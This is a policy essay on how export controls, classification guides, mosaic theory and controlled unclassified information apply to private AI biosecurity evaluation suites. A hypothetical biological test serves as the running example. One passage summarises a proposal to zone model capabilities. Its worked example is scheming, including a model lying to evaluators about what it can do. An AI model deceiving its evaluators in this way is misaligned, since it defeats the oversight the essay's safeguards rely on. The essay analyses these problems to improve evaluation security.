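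The expert's unpublished answer is a harder case. Suppose it explains how to solve a production problem that the expert has met in the laboratory but never written about. The fundamental-research exclusion does not apply, because the developer wants to keep the answer secret. For most listed pathogens, three of the four people can still see it without a licence, because their countries belong to the Australia Group. If it concerns a militarised agent, all four need a State Department licence. The Canadian's former Chinese citizenship then matters, because the department generally refuses licences for countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

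A transcript cannot be sorted so neatly in advance, because it might contain any of these things. *Just Security* argues that a publicly available model's answers are not automatically public information, since each answer goes to one user. A model can also combine public facts into something new. An answer that only repeats a textbook should be safe to share, but someone has to check that this is all it does. A wrong answer is probably not controlled either, because it is not necessary for producing anything. However, it may take one of the foreign experts to spot the error.

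Checking every answer would be slow. According to *Just Security*, classifying technical information takes hours of expert analysis. If the model answers each of the 100 biological questions ten times, checking all 1,000 answers would take 500 hours, even at half an hour each.

It makes more sense to sort the questions by topic before the test. If the developer puts ricin, saxitoxin and militarised agents into a separate set for US persons, the British, German and Canadian evaluators can probably work on the rest without a licence, and only the South African would still need one. The model might still produce material on an excluded subject, so a US person should be able to stop the session and review the log. *Just Security* recommends that AI companies adopt technology control plans, which universities and defence contractors already use. These plans combine staff screening, access limits,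 logging, training and audits.

The British institute is in much the same position as the British evaluator. The developer can usually send it unpublished answers about listed pathogens without a Commerce licence, but needs a State Department licence to send technical data on militarised agents, because the ITAR exemptions for close allies leave out biological agents. The institute must also get approval under the ITAR before showing that data to its staff from other countries.

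### How the WMDP benchmark avoided the problem

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, released in 2024, was instead meant to be a public test of hazardous knowledge that any researcher could use. The published version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.

The benchmark's questions test knowledge that leads up to, is close to, or is part of dangerous knowledge. Experts wrote and checked the questions, and the builders reported filtering out sensitive and export-controlled information before release. Once the benchmark was public, researchers could share it across borders without checking each colleague's citizenship.

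A developer has to filter out ITAR data before putting test material online. The ITAR do not list posting on a website as one of the ordinary routes into the public domain, so a developer cannot safely post the data and then claim that it is in the public domain.

Filtering also makes the test less informative. A low WMDP score is fairly reassuring, since a model that lacks the surrounding knowledge is unlikely to have the dangerous details. A high score is ambiguous, because the model may know the surrounding science without being able to supply those details. Public questions can also end up in training data. WMDP is therefore a good template for a first screening test, but it cannot replace the private questions a developer needs to test a capable model.

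### Do licences weaken biosecurity testing?

Bloomfield and colleagues argue that export control is making those private tests worse. Many leading biosecurity experts are foreign, and getting a licence can take a month or more, while competitive pressure pushes developers to finish testing in weeks. A developer can delay the release, exclude foreign experts or risk breaking the law. The article summarises their longer white paper, which sets out the legal argument in more detail.

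A separate EAR rule forbids US persons anywhere in the world to provide services that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues worry that an American who gets a model to describe such work during a test might fear prosecution. They think a genuine safety test should not count as such a service, but they want the Commerce Department to say so.

In October 2025, OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". It asked for general authorisations covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests, so that companies would not need individual licences.

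The legal risk is real, but there is little evidence of damage. The article does not identify a test that a developer cancelled, shortened or delayed because of a licence. OpenAI's statement is useful evidence of the burden, but the company was also asking for lighter regulation of its own work. The article lists the British government's AI institute among the outside partners that American developers regularly use, so the rules have not prevented foreign collaboration altogether.

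The problem is also narrower than the article's opening suggests. Its examples of foreign experts come from Canada, Britain and the European Union, and it later acknowledges that the EAR usually require no licence for them. The serious delays affect ITAR data, a few toxins and experts from outside the Australia Group. Both departments can issue licences that last several years and cover repeated disclosures to named people. A developer with a stable panel could apply well before its next model is ready.

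An unexpected result late in testing is much harder to handle. Suppose the model gives surprisingly detailed answers about a militarised agent, and the four foreign evaluators include the only specialists on three of the 20 steps. Fifteen of the 100 biological questions would then lack an expert grader until a licence arrived. A month's wait would run past the release date if the company planned to release the model in two weeks. The criticism is strongest here, because evaluators most need outside help when a model's answers are more detailed than anyone expected.

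There is still a good case for keeping the controls. Officials cannot classify a private company's own biological answers, so export control may be the only secrecy law that applies to them. Without it, the developer could lawfully send a working answer key to almost anyone abroad. Officials reviewing a licence application consider whether the recipient can store the material securely, how it will be used and whether it might be diverted to a weapons programme, which are all sensible things to check for an answer key.

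Export controls can also apply to unlisted items. *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that longstanding "catch-all" rules already make it difficult to use American AI systems to help others build weapons. These rules can apply to any American software or technology when the supplier knows of a forbidden use. *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk* adds that the Commerce Department can restrict dangerous biological information faster than Congress or the courts could.

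Bloomfield and colleagues themselves recognise that export-control rules also give developers a useful incentive to find out what a model knows before releasing it. If a public model gives controlled information to foreign users, its developer may be responsible for an illegal export. Weakening the rules too broadly would weaken that incentive.

The proposed remedy is therefore fairly modest. It consists of official guidance, licence decisions within a guaranteed time, and a narrow exemption for approved organisations that test models with foreign specialists. The exemption could be limited to people from low-risk countries and could require personnel screening, records for government review and regular audits. These changes would improve on the present rules, which let any of the eight US persons read the answer key without a security check, while a vetted British specialist may have to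 wait a month for part of it. The State Department should act first, because its rules make no general exception for allied experts on biological agents.

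## Setting a secrecy level for each element with a classification guide

Unlike export-control rules, which determine who may receive the developer's biological answers, classification ranks those answers by how much harm a leak would do. It does so under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The order was still in force in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the government, issued new appeal procedures under it. The office's director explained the procedures in its *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

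### The order's tests for secrecy

Original classification is the first decision that a piece of information must be secret. An official can make that decision only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has original classification authority, which comes from the President or through a written delegation.
2. The government owns, controls or produced the information, or someone else produced it for the government.
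3. The information falls into one of eight categories, such as weapons of mass destruction or scientific matters relating to national security.
4. The official can describe the damage to national security that one could reasonably expect from a leak.

National security here means national defence and foreign relations, including defence against transnational terrorism. Arvin Quist, a classification officer at Oak Ridge, wrote a handbook on classification decisions in 1993, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online. In the chapter *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, he says that damage to national security is the hardest of the main requirements for classification to establish.

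The expected damage also sets the level. Confidential requires "damage", Secret "serious damage" and Top Secret "exceptionally grave damage". The order gives no examples of each degree of damage. In *Classification Levels*, Quist treats disclosure at each level as roughly ten times as harmful as disclosure at the level below. He expects scientific information to reach Top Secret only rarely, for something as important as a radically new weapon. Technical facts that a competent person could work out with readily available equipment should generally go no higher than Confidential.

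Quist was working under a 1982 order that required officials to protect information at the higher level while they were unsure. Under the 2009 order, officials must instead choose the lower level if there is significant doubt about the level, and they cannot classify the information if there is significant doubt about the need for secrecy.

Officials also cannot classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or mistakes, to spare a person or organisation embarrassment, to restrain competition, or to delay the release of something that does not need protection. An agency that botched the grading of the developer's test could not classify the score to hide the mistake. Officials cannot classify basic scientific research either, unless it is clearly related to national security. This rule may keep fewer of the 100 biological questions from being classified than it seems to, because an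 official could argue that even a question on ordinary cell culture is clearly related to national security once it is part of a weapons test.

The official must also set a date or event that ends the secrecy. The standard term is ten years if no earlier date is suitable, or up to 25 if the information will stay sensitive for longer. Key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction and the identities of human intelligence sources can stay secret beyond 25 years.

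In practice, secrecy only delays disclosure, as Quist's chapter on duration explains. In 1970, a Defense Department task force judged that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for five years and that one year was a more reasonable expectation. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, disagreed and cited the country's success in keeping its submarine detection work secret. Quist says the risk of a leak rises with the number of people who know the secret. For careless conversation, the risk seems to rise with the square of that number, because the number of pairs who might talk grows at roughly that rate. The 12 evaluators form 66 pairs, while a team of 24 would form 276.

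### When a company's test becomes classifiable

The developer's biological questions stay outside this system while it works alone, but working with an agency can bring them in. In *Can the Information Be Controlled by the Government?*, Quist quotes a Defense Department rule from 1986. Officials could not classify the product of private research until the government acquired a proprietary interest in it, unless it incorporated or revealed classified information that the researchers had already received. The result therefore depends on the arrangement:

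- **An agency pays the developer to write questions.** The developer produces them for the government, so officials can classify them.
- **An agency briefs the question-writers on a classified threat assessment.** Any question that reveals part of the briefing is already classified, whoever pays for it.
- **An agency runs the developer's existing suite in its own laboratory.** Officials can classify the transcripts and scores as government products, but the questions still belong to the developer.

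Under the last arrangement, a company could be unable to read the results of its own test. The order also covers information under government "control", a looser term than ownership. Before lending an agency a copy of the questions, the developer should settle in writing whether the loan gives the agency control of them.

A contractor or grantee who produces something that seems to need classification must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide. The order provides no such process for a company without government ties, even if the company wants officials to classify an alarming answer.

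### How a classification guide works

Most classification decisions are derivative, meaning that they carry an existing decision into a new document, for example when someone summarises a secret report. According to figures Quist cites, federal agencies made about 512,000 original decisions and 6.6 million derivative ones in the 1991 fiscal year. Derivative classification does not require original classification authority, and contractor staff also do it under the industrial security rules on eCFR.

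A classification guide lists the elements of a subject that must be secret, with a level and duration for each, so that people can classify documents written later. An official with authority to classify at the guide's highest level must approve it personally. According to the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), agencies must write the rulings of the government's declassification appeals panel into their guides.

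In his overview of classification, Quist recommends defining each element precisely and giving a specific reason for its secrecy. If officials can give only a vague reason, he writes, the information probably should not be classified. Managers often want an unclassified guide because they can hand it out freely, but Quist found such guides usually too general. Some classified "significant advances" in a technology without explaining what counted as significant. A precise guide to a technical subject usually has to be classified. A precise guide to the example suite would also have to be classified, because naming the critical steps would reveal them.

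The Energy Department restricts its current guides, but Quist reproduces parts of the Manhattan Project's security manual of November 1945. The manual classified complete flow sheets for a critical step in making bomb material as Secret, and incomplete flow sheets, or operating details for a non-critical step, as Confidential. These distinctions between complete and partial information, and between critical and non-critical steps, also suit a biological answer key.

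The Defense Department points out in its handbook for writers of classification guides that privacy rules or export restrictions may still prevent the release of an unclassified element (DoD, 1999).

### A guide for the example suite

Suppose an agency commissions the biological part of the suite, and the guide below takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer working alone could adopt the same table as company policy but would have to enforce the levels through employment contracts. The guide omits the nuclear questions because the Energy Department decides their status.

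| Element | Level | Specific harm from disclosure | What lowers the level | Review date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact that the test exists | Unclassified | None; developers announce such tests | Not applicable | None |
| Topic (biological weapons) | Unclassified | None; developers name it in their safety policies | Not applicable | None |
| List of the 20 steps, with critical ones marked | Secret | Gives a hostile group an expert plan and shows where to concentrate its effort | A reliable public source identifies the same steps | 1 July 2027 |
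| Single question | Unclassified, unless its wording gives away part of a secret answer | Little, if it only names a known problem | Not applicable | 1 July 2027 |
| Expert's answer, non-critical step | Confidential | Saves a weapons programme some trial and error | A textbook or journal gives the same answer | 1 July 2027 |
| Expert's answer, critical step | Secret | Removes an obstacle that could stop a weapons programme or delay it for years | A textbook or journal gives the same answer | 1 July 2027 |
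| Elicitation method | Secret | Lets an outsider extract critical answers from models already in public use | The method becomes widely known or stops working on available models | 1 April 2027 |
| Total score | Unclassified | Little; it does not show which steps the model can help with | Not applicable | 1 April 2027 |
| Score for each step | Confidential, whether high or low | Shows a weapon-maker which model to consult on which step | The model goes out of use | 1 April 2027 |
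| Threshold for stronger safeguards | Confidential | Lets a developer tune a dangerous model to score just below it and avoid safeguards | The agency replaces the threshold | 1 April 2027 |

The review dates come much earlier than the end of secrecy, which could be ten years away. At each review, an official decides whether the stated harm is still realistic.

The total score is unclassified partly because it is useful to the public. Quist's handbook lists eight kinds of benefit from disclosure, including scientific progress and public discussion, to weigh against the risks. Outsiders can use the score to ask why a company released a high-scoring model, and a weapon-maker learns almost nothing from it as long as the questions stay private.

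The threshold is operational information and the answers are scientific information, a distinction Quist draws in *Subjective and Objective Secrets*. Officials choose the threshold, so no foreign laboratory can discover it by experiment, and officials can replace it if it leaks. The answers are biological facts, which a laboratory might discover independently and officials cannot change after a leak.

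Under the guide, the secrecy level of the expert answers can be lowered only after they are published in a textbook or journal. An answer from a public chatbot would not be enough, because the expert's answer key would still confirm that it was correct.

A reviewer applies the guide one passage at a time. Suppose a paragraph in the draft write-up reports that the model got five out of five on step 7, a critical step, and then describes the method it recommended. The score is Confidential and the correct method is Secret, so the reviewer marks the whole paragraph Secret, names the guide as the source and copies the longer of the two durations. A transcript's level depends on what it contains, so it is safest to store it as Secret until someone has read it.

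If the guide doesn't cover a passage, the reviewer cannot choose a level and must refer the passage to an official with original classification authority. The same official would decide whether the 100 questions need a higher level as a compilation than they do individually.

### Classifying by content or by capability

This guide classifies mainly by content. In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, instead propose tying security to a model's capability.

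One proposal would break each dangerous capability into the simpler skills it requires. Its example is a thief who wants to empty a bank vault, who must be able to pick locks and, before that, to hold the tools. Developers would agree on these precursor skills and arrange them in zones leading up to a red line, meaning a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They would report each skill to a government AI institute as soon as an internal test found it. The institute would protect the information more strictly the closer the skill was to the red line, and would classify it if necessary.

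Pistillo and Stix use scheming as their worked example, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. An early zone contains the model's ability to reason about itself, and a much later one contains its ability to lie to evaluators about what it can do. They leave open which zone should match which secrecy level. For the example suite, an early zone might be answering textbook questions and a late one solving every critical step.

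Pistillo and Stix argue that such information may well be classifiable, because the executive order covers the capabilities of systems relating to national security. But this meets only one of the order's four conditions. For a company's report on its own model to be classified, the government would also have to own or control it. Pistillo and Stix also want secrecy to prevent a race between developers, which may conflict with the order's ban on classifying information to restrain competition.

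The proposal has the advantage of tightening security before a model becomes dangerous. It works well for scores, transcripts and elicitation methods, whose hazard depends on what the model can do, but badly for answer keys, because an expert's solution to a critical step is just as useful to a weapon-maker even if the model scored zero.

Rapid improvement causes trouble for both approaches. Suppose the developer's model scores 20 out of 100 in January, 55 in April and 90 in July, and its July output includes a method that no expert had thought of. The content guide has no entry for that method, and an agency could take 30 days to classify it. The model might be on sale by then. Journals may also have published some of the expert answers that were Secret in January, but staff would have to keep treating those answers as Secret until an official changed the guide.

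Under a capability rule, the January transcripts would have been in a low zone, perhaps on ordinary laptops. If evaluators found in July that a better elicitation method raised the January model's score to 70, those transcripts would have had too little protection for six months, and nobody could be sure of recovering every copy. The July records would have too much protection, because even the textbook answers among them would move into the strictest zone. They might stay there even after several public models had crossed the same red line and there was little reason to keep another crossing secret.

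A secrecy level based on a model's capability can also reveal that capability. If one model's records are Confidential and its successor's are Secret, anyone who hears about the change learns that the successor is more dangerous. The example guide avoids this by assigning the same level to every step score, high or low.

It makes sense to classify the steps and answers by content, and to review the level of everything else when capabilities change. A new model, a better elicitation method or a rival's public release should each prompt a review without waiting for the date in the table. Evaluators and reviewers cannot change a level themselves, so an official with original classification authority must be able to respond within days.

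## Judging when harmless test items become sensitive together

The example guide leaves most of the 100 biological questions unclassified but makes the list of 20 steps Secret. These two entries conflict if someone publishes all the questions in order, because a biologist could read the list of steps directly from them. Such a collection is a compilation, and lawyers use the term "mosaic theory" for the argument that harmless pieces can add up to a secret.

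### The rule on compilations

The Obama administration's order, in its section on the limits of classification, lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals "an additional association or relationship" that the items do not reveal individually. That association must also meet the order's usual tests, so the rule, like the guide, does not bind a developer working alone.

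A test's size alone is therefore no reason to keep it secret. A hundred miscellaneous questions from a biology textbook reveal little more about weapons than one does. Two questions could be enough to justify secrecy if one is about a material, the other is about a piece of equipment, and only their presence in the same test suggests using the two together.

### Mosaic theory in the courts

The theory developed in cases about spying. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave an early statement of it in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued over the alleged warrantless interception of their international messages. They needed to know whether the NSA had acquired any of those messages, but the Secretary of Defense refused to confirm or deny it.

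Judge Robb rejected as naive the plaintiffs' view that a bare yes or no would reveal nothing about the agency's methods. He reasoned that a foreign government might have corresponded with several of the plaintiffs and would know which circuits had carried the messages. If it learned which plaintiffs' messages the NSA had and had not acquired, it could work out which circuits the agency was monitoring. Robb compared modern intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces.

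His reasoning is specific enough for a reader to check, but it badly damaged the plaintiffs' case, most of which depended on the answer they could not get. Judge Bazelon, who wanted the full court to rehear the case, objected that the government could now use secrecy to shield unlawful surveillance. He also pointed out that Senate hearings had already made one of the two interception programmes public. The trial judge had heard the NSA's secret evidence and still saw no danger in confirming whether that programme had picked up a plaintiff's telegrams.

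The U.S. Supreme Court adopted the same reasoning seven years later in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The case concerned MKULTRA, a CIA research project of the 1950s and 1960s on controlling human behaviour, in which researchers secretly gave people drugs such as LSD. At least 80 institutions and 185 private researchers took part. Two people requested the names of these institutions and researchers under the Freedom of Information Act. The CIA named the 59 institutions that had consented to disclosure and withheld the names of the other 21 and of all the researchers.

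The Court allowed this. Someone who knew the field and learned which university had done the work could often deduce who the researchers were. The requesters hardly disputed the point. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents* (1984), they said they wanted the institutions' names so they could identify the researchers and talk to them.

Justice Marshall agreed with the result but objected to the majority's broad definition of an intelligence source. He called the class of information the majority protected "boundless", since it seemed to include even road maps and telephone books. He accepted that the CIA could withhold facts that would lead an observer to a confidential source.

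*Sims* rested on a statute that protects the CIA's sources and methods. An agency that wanted to withhold a biology test would normally have to rely on the executive order instead. Judges can decide for themselves whether the agency has applied the order properly, though they still give it a fair amount of leeway. The Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act notes that courts accept some speculation in any prediction of harm. It cites a 2017 ruling that let the government withhold printouts from Westlaw, a commercial legal database, because the court accepted that together they could reveal secrets that were not evident from each document alone.

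### Pozen's critique and the government's reply

Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but that people usually offer it as an argument. The government has made that argument more often since the September 2001 attacks, according to Just Security.

In 2005 David Pozen, then a law student, criticised the theory in the *Yale Law Journal*. *Sum of Its Parts*, a WNYC Studios radio item that includes an interview with him, reports his view that the theory is by nature especially prone to abuse. It can justify withholding almost anything, because any fact might combine with something an adversary already knows, and a requester cannot prove that no dangerous combination exists. Pointing out that a document looks trivial does not help the requester either, because the theory is about facts that look trivial.

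The government had argued in its *Sims* brief that hostile intelligence services have the means to collect everything public and the skill to draw conclusions from it, and that courts should defer to the Director of Central Intelligence because he knows things that judges do not. The requesters argued that the CIA could not name 59 institutions and then refuse to name the rest. The government replied that such a rule would lead to fewer disclosures, because a director would worry that each one might undermine later refusals. The Supreme Court agreed, and added that even explaining why something must stay secret could give a foreign service useful information.

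The reply about earlier disclosures is also convincing for AI tests. A developer that publishes ten of a test's 100 questions to show what the test is like should not have to publish the other 90.

The argument about skilled adversaries carries over less well. A foreign weapons programme that could reconstruct the 20 steps from scattered questions probably has experts who could list them without the questions. A novice would gain much more from the list but would struggle to reconstruct it, unless a capable AI model did the work.

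The FBI once ran a test, Operation Mosaic, to show that readers could piece together its records. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice*, the bureau's director, William Webster, described the test in a 1982 article. He wrote that requesters could learn about sensitive sources and investigations by combining released files with other files or with what they already knew. The Department of Justice's case summary, *Shapiro v. DOJ* (2018), calls the operation a "research and public relations effort", which is a reason to treat its findings with some caution.

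The researcher Ryan Shapiro asked for the records. The FBI first listed 28 files as relevant or possibly relevant, then told him they were either unrelated or destroyed. In 2019 the appeals court found that explanation inadequate and sent the case back.

### What a whole test suite gives away

A test suite shows what its authors think matters. In *Sims*, the Supreme Court gave the example of an obscure East European technical journal. Anyone could subscribe to it, but a rival who learned that the CIA did so would know what interested the agency. Similarly, a question taken from a public textbook shows which page an expert thought worth testing.

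File numbering can reveal the order of the steps. If questions 31 to 35 cover one step and questions 36 to 40 cover the next, a reader who sees numbers 33 and 38 knows which step comes first. Shuffling the numbers before any release prevents this. The number of questions on each step can also suggest which steps the writers consider hardest, because they may write more questions about those. The example suite avoids this by having five questions on every step.

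The results show where models still fail. A single right or wrong mark reveals little, but the five marks for step 7 add up to the score for that step, which the guide classifies as Confidential. This is the clearest case of a compilation in the suite, since the association is simple addition and the guide already describes the harm. The lowest totals would also show a weapon-maker which steps still need a human specialist.

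### How quickly released questions cover the steps

If the developer releases each of the 100 questions independently with probability *p*, all five questions on a given step stay private with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. The release touches a step if it includes at least one of that step's questions, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. It touches all 20 steps with probability [1 − (1 − *p*)⁵]²⁰.

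| Probability of releasing each question | Questions released on average | Chance of touching a given step | Steps touched on average | Chance of touching all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 67% | 13.4 | 0.04% |
| 0.4 | 40 | 92% | 18.4 | 20% |
| 0.6 | 60 | 99% | 19.8 | 81% |

Tripling the number of questions released makes full coverage about 2,000 times as likely. The low figure in the first row is only partly reassuring, because a release of about 20 questions still touches 13 of the 20 steps on average, and a reader may not need all 20 steps to draw the feared inference. If only five steps are critical, the chance of touching all five is 14% at *p* = 0.2.

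The calculation assumes that each question belongs to one step, that readers can tell which step it is, and that questions are chosen independently of each other. The last assumption is the least realistic, since developers choose what to publish. Twenty questions could cover only four steps, if they include all five questions on each, or all 20 steps, if they include one on each. A limit on the number of questions is therefore a poor safeguard by itself.

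A question about a step in a process also does not disclose how to carry it out. A reader who has a question on every step has an outline of what the test writers thought worth asking, but no answers, and may not realise that the outline is complete.

### Testing a claim before accepting it

Anyone who wants to withhold questions as a compilation should first write down the inference they fear. For example, they might write that a biologist with these 30 questions could tell that steps 4, 7 and 12 are the critical ones. They should write this down even though the claim may itself have to be secret, because the Supreme Court was right that an explanation can reveal information. In *Halkin*, the NSA explained its position to the judges in secret affidavits and closed testimony, and a reviewer with access to the suite can likewise read a secret note.

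The next step is to test whether a reader can make the inference. The developer could give the questions proposed for release, along with everything already published from the suite, to a trusted biologist who has never seen the suite. The biologist would try to list the steps, put them in order and mark the critical ones. A second biologist would attempt the same task from the public literature alone.

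Suppose a biologist who has the questions identifies 16 of the 20 steps. If a second biologist without them identifies 15, the questions add almost nothing. If the second identifies only six, the claim that the questions are sensitive together deserves to be taken seriously. Biologists differ in ability, so several pairs would be better than one. The developer could also try the task on a language model running on its own servers, but sending the questions to another company's model would itself be a release.

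Reviewers also need a running record of everything that has left the developer. Suppose the developer makes three releases over two years, each time choosing independently from all 100 questions with *p* = 0.2. Each release has only a 0.04% chance of including a question about every step. After three releases, each question has a 51% chance of still being private, and there is a 49% chance that the released questions together cover every step. Someone who approved each release separately would not see this combined risk. The record should list every released question by step, date and recipient, and include examples shown in papers, talks and demonstrations.

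Gaps in what a developer publishes matter too, just as the messages the NSA had not acquired mattered in *Halkin*. If a public textbook lists the same 20 steps and the developer has published questions on 13 of them, readers may guess that the other seven are the sensitive ones. Withholding some harmless questions without explanation would make that guess less reliable.

It is important to notice early when harmless items form a sensitive pattern. Under the executive order, officials can reclassify information that they have declassified and released only if, among other conditions, they can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. A question that has been on the web for a month will rarely meet that condition. Published questions that were never secret are just as hard to recover, so a late compilation claim can usually protect only what remains unpublished.

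A claim should fail if it doesn't identify what someone could infer from the questions together. The order requires an additional association, and an official who says only that the questions might help someone build up a picture has not identified one. A claim should also cover no more material than necessary. Lawfare reported that in 2017 Judge Randolph Moss let the FBI withhold internal records of its searches where their release would help a reader assemble a mosaic, but only case by case. If the developer's biologists can pick out three critical steps from the 15 questions about them, that is a reason to withhold some or all of those 15, but withholding any of the other 85 requires a separate reason.

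## Using controlled unclassified information as a middle tier

Some of the developer's biological questions may be too sensitive to publish even though no official could show that a leak would damage national security. Such material cannot be classified. The American government handles much of it as controlled unclassified information (CUI), which agencies must mark and store securely but can share with people who have no security clearance.

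### From a hundred markings to one registry

Agencies used to invent their own markings for sensitive documents that were not classified. Steven Aftergood of *Secrecy News* mentioned "sensitive but unclassified", "for official use only" and over a hundred more. Many had no clear public definition, according to the Center for Effective Government's *New Executive Order Reforms Controlled Unclassified Information*. The White House's *Executive Order 13556* (2010) replaced them with a single system. The order says the old patchwork led to inconsistent protection and needless obstacles to sharing, and that agencies often hid their policies from the public.

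The order put the National Archives in charge of a public registry of categories. Agencies can restrict unclassified information only if it fits one of these categories, and each category must be based on a law, regulation or government-wide policy that requires or permits protection. An agency head's general authority to run the agency is not enough. If there is significant doubt about whether information should be CUI, officials must not designate it as CUI.

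The change was slow. A page archived in 2017, the Department of Energy's *Controlled Unclassified Information and E.O. 13556*, still described policies under the order as unfinished, although the detailed rules had taken effect in November 2016. eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) gives those rules as they stood in June 2026. They divide CUI into two forms:

- **CUI Basic** is information that a law or policy tells agencies to protect without saying how. One standard set of controls applies to all of it.
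- **CUI Specified** is information whose governing law or policy sets out particular controls. These may be stricter than the standard set or merely different, so Specified is not a higher level of secrecy than Basic.

An agency can narrow the readership further with a "limited dissemination control", but it must choose one from an approved list. The National Archives' *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* page lists FED ONLY, for federal employees and military personnel, and NOFORN, which excludes foreign governments and anyone who is not a US citizen. The software vendor Agile IT's *What is CUI* also lists DL ONLY, which limits a document to the people on a distribution list.

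The choice would determine which evaluators could read the example suite. FED ONLY would exclude all 12, because they work for a private company. NOFORN would exclude the four foreign evaluators and any of the eight US persons who are permanent residents, although export control lets those residents read the same file. A distribution list would fit best.

### A government purpose instead of a clearance

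A reader of controlled unclassified information (CUI) needs a "lawful government purpose" rather than a clearance and a need-to-know. Such a purpose is any activity that the US government authorizes or recognizes as within its own legal authority or that of bodies such as state police. A training template from the contractor Tutor Perini describes this test as similar to need-to-know but "intentionally less stringent". The sender of CUI must also reasonably expect that recipients are authorized and have a basic understanding of how to handle it.

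Unlike the rules for classified information, the rules for CUI Basic tell holders to encourage access for anyone who qualifies. An agency that wanted a virologist to check five answers could send them to her without waiting for her to get a clearance. If export controls allowed it, the agency could also share CUI with the British institute, ideally under a written agreement.

However, the government has to recognise the purpose. A university scientist who suspects that the test is badly designed and wants to check it on his own initiative does not qualify until an agency accepts that his work serves a recognised purpose. CUI gives an agency many more reviewers to choose from, but critics still need the agency's approval.

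A CUI marking does not protect a document from release under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency must decide each request based on the document's content and the Act's exemptions. A developer should therefore ask which exemption would cover its evaluation questions before sharing them with an agency.

### What a company must do to hold it

The CUI rules bind agencies directly. They apply to companies through contracts and other agreements, which normally require compliance with NIST SP 800-171, a security standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Defense Department still enforces Revision 2, although NIST published Revision 3 in 2024. Revision 2 has 110 controls, on matters such as who can log in, how the company monitors its systems and what it does after a breach. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) notes that defence contractors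 must also report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

The department checks compliance through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Level 1 covers ordinary non-public contract information, Level 2 covers CUI, and Level 3 adds a government assessment. Companies began assessing themselves in November 2025, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements*. Many of those handling CUI would have needed a certificate from an outside assessor from 10 November 2026, but the department suspended that requirement on 13 July because of the cost to small firms.

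The Small Business Administration said the cost for an individual firm could reach nearly $600,000. At a House hearing on 18 November, the head of a five-person company said it had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare for a Level 2 assessment, pay the assessor and fix any faults, as MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reported. Both figures come from supporters of reform, so they may not be typical.

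The suspension affects how compliance is checked, but the security duties remain. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors, told the department that nothing can substitute for an outside assessment. It has an interest in saying so, but self-assessments can be inaccurate. In November 2026 two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, paid $13 million to settle allegations that included inaccurate assessments of their own security. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) notes that the government did not allege any breach. It sued under a law against knowingly false claims for payment, which makes a careless self-assessment expensive if discovered.

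By September, the department's reform task force had received more than 1,100 responses from industry, over half of which supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). In October, the task force outlined short- and medium-term changes to the programme, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

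Universities have a similar complaint. Cummings (2026) reports in *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* that EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, asked the task force for more flexible requirements. The requirements affect biological testing because even if a professor doesn't need a clearance to read a CUI answer key, her university still needs a compliant computer system to store it.

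Civilian agencies have no common contract rule for controlled unclassified information (CUI). Ward & Berry's *The FAR Overhaul’s CUI Rule Heads to Formal Rulemaking* describes their present practice as ad hoc. The council that writes the Federal Acquisition Regulation proposed a government-wide rule in January 2025 and a revised version on 23 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *RFO Rulemaking Gives Contractors a Second Opportunity to Comment on FAR CUI* (2026) says the revision allows 72 hours to report an incident and drops a duty to report material that might be CUI. The rule was still a proposal in August 2026.

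Under the proposal, agencies would have to list the CUI in each contract on a standard form, so a developer would know before signing which parts of a test it had to protect. National Law Review notes that only contracts for commercial off-the-shelf items would be exempt. An agency would probably not need the form to buy the same chatbot subscription sold to the public, but it would need one to commission a biological test involving CUI.

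### Which parts of the suite could be CUI

Information can be CUI only if it has a link to the government, so whether an evaluation question qualifies can depend on who has the copy. Material in a developer's own systems qualifies only if it came from an agency or if the developer created or held it for one.

| Material | Government link | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| Suite that the developer wrote and ran alone | None | Not CUI |
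| Questions and answers that an agency paid for | The developer produced them for an agency | CUI where a category fits, most plausibly export-controlled information |
| Developer's own suite, lent to an agency | The agency holds a copy | The agency's copy may be CUI as proprietary business information; the developer's original is not |
| Transcripts and scores that an agency produced and sent back | They came from an agency | CUI on the developer's servers too, if a category fits |
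| Nuclear question that the Energy Department has reviewed and found unclassified | The department holds a copy | The department's copy may be Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information |

Evaluation material may be harder to fit into a category than to link to the government. A January 2015 copy of the National Archives registry defines Controlled Technical Information as having a military or space application. That might cover an answer about a militarised agent but not one about an ordinary pathogen. The export-control category covers unpublished production technology for listed pathogens, but probably not the model's score on each step.

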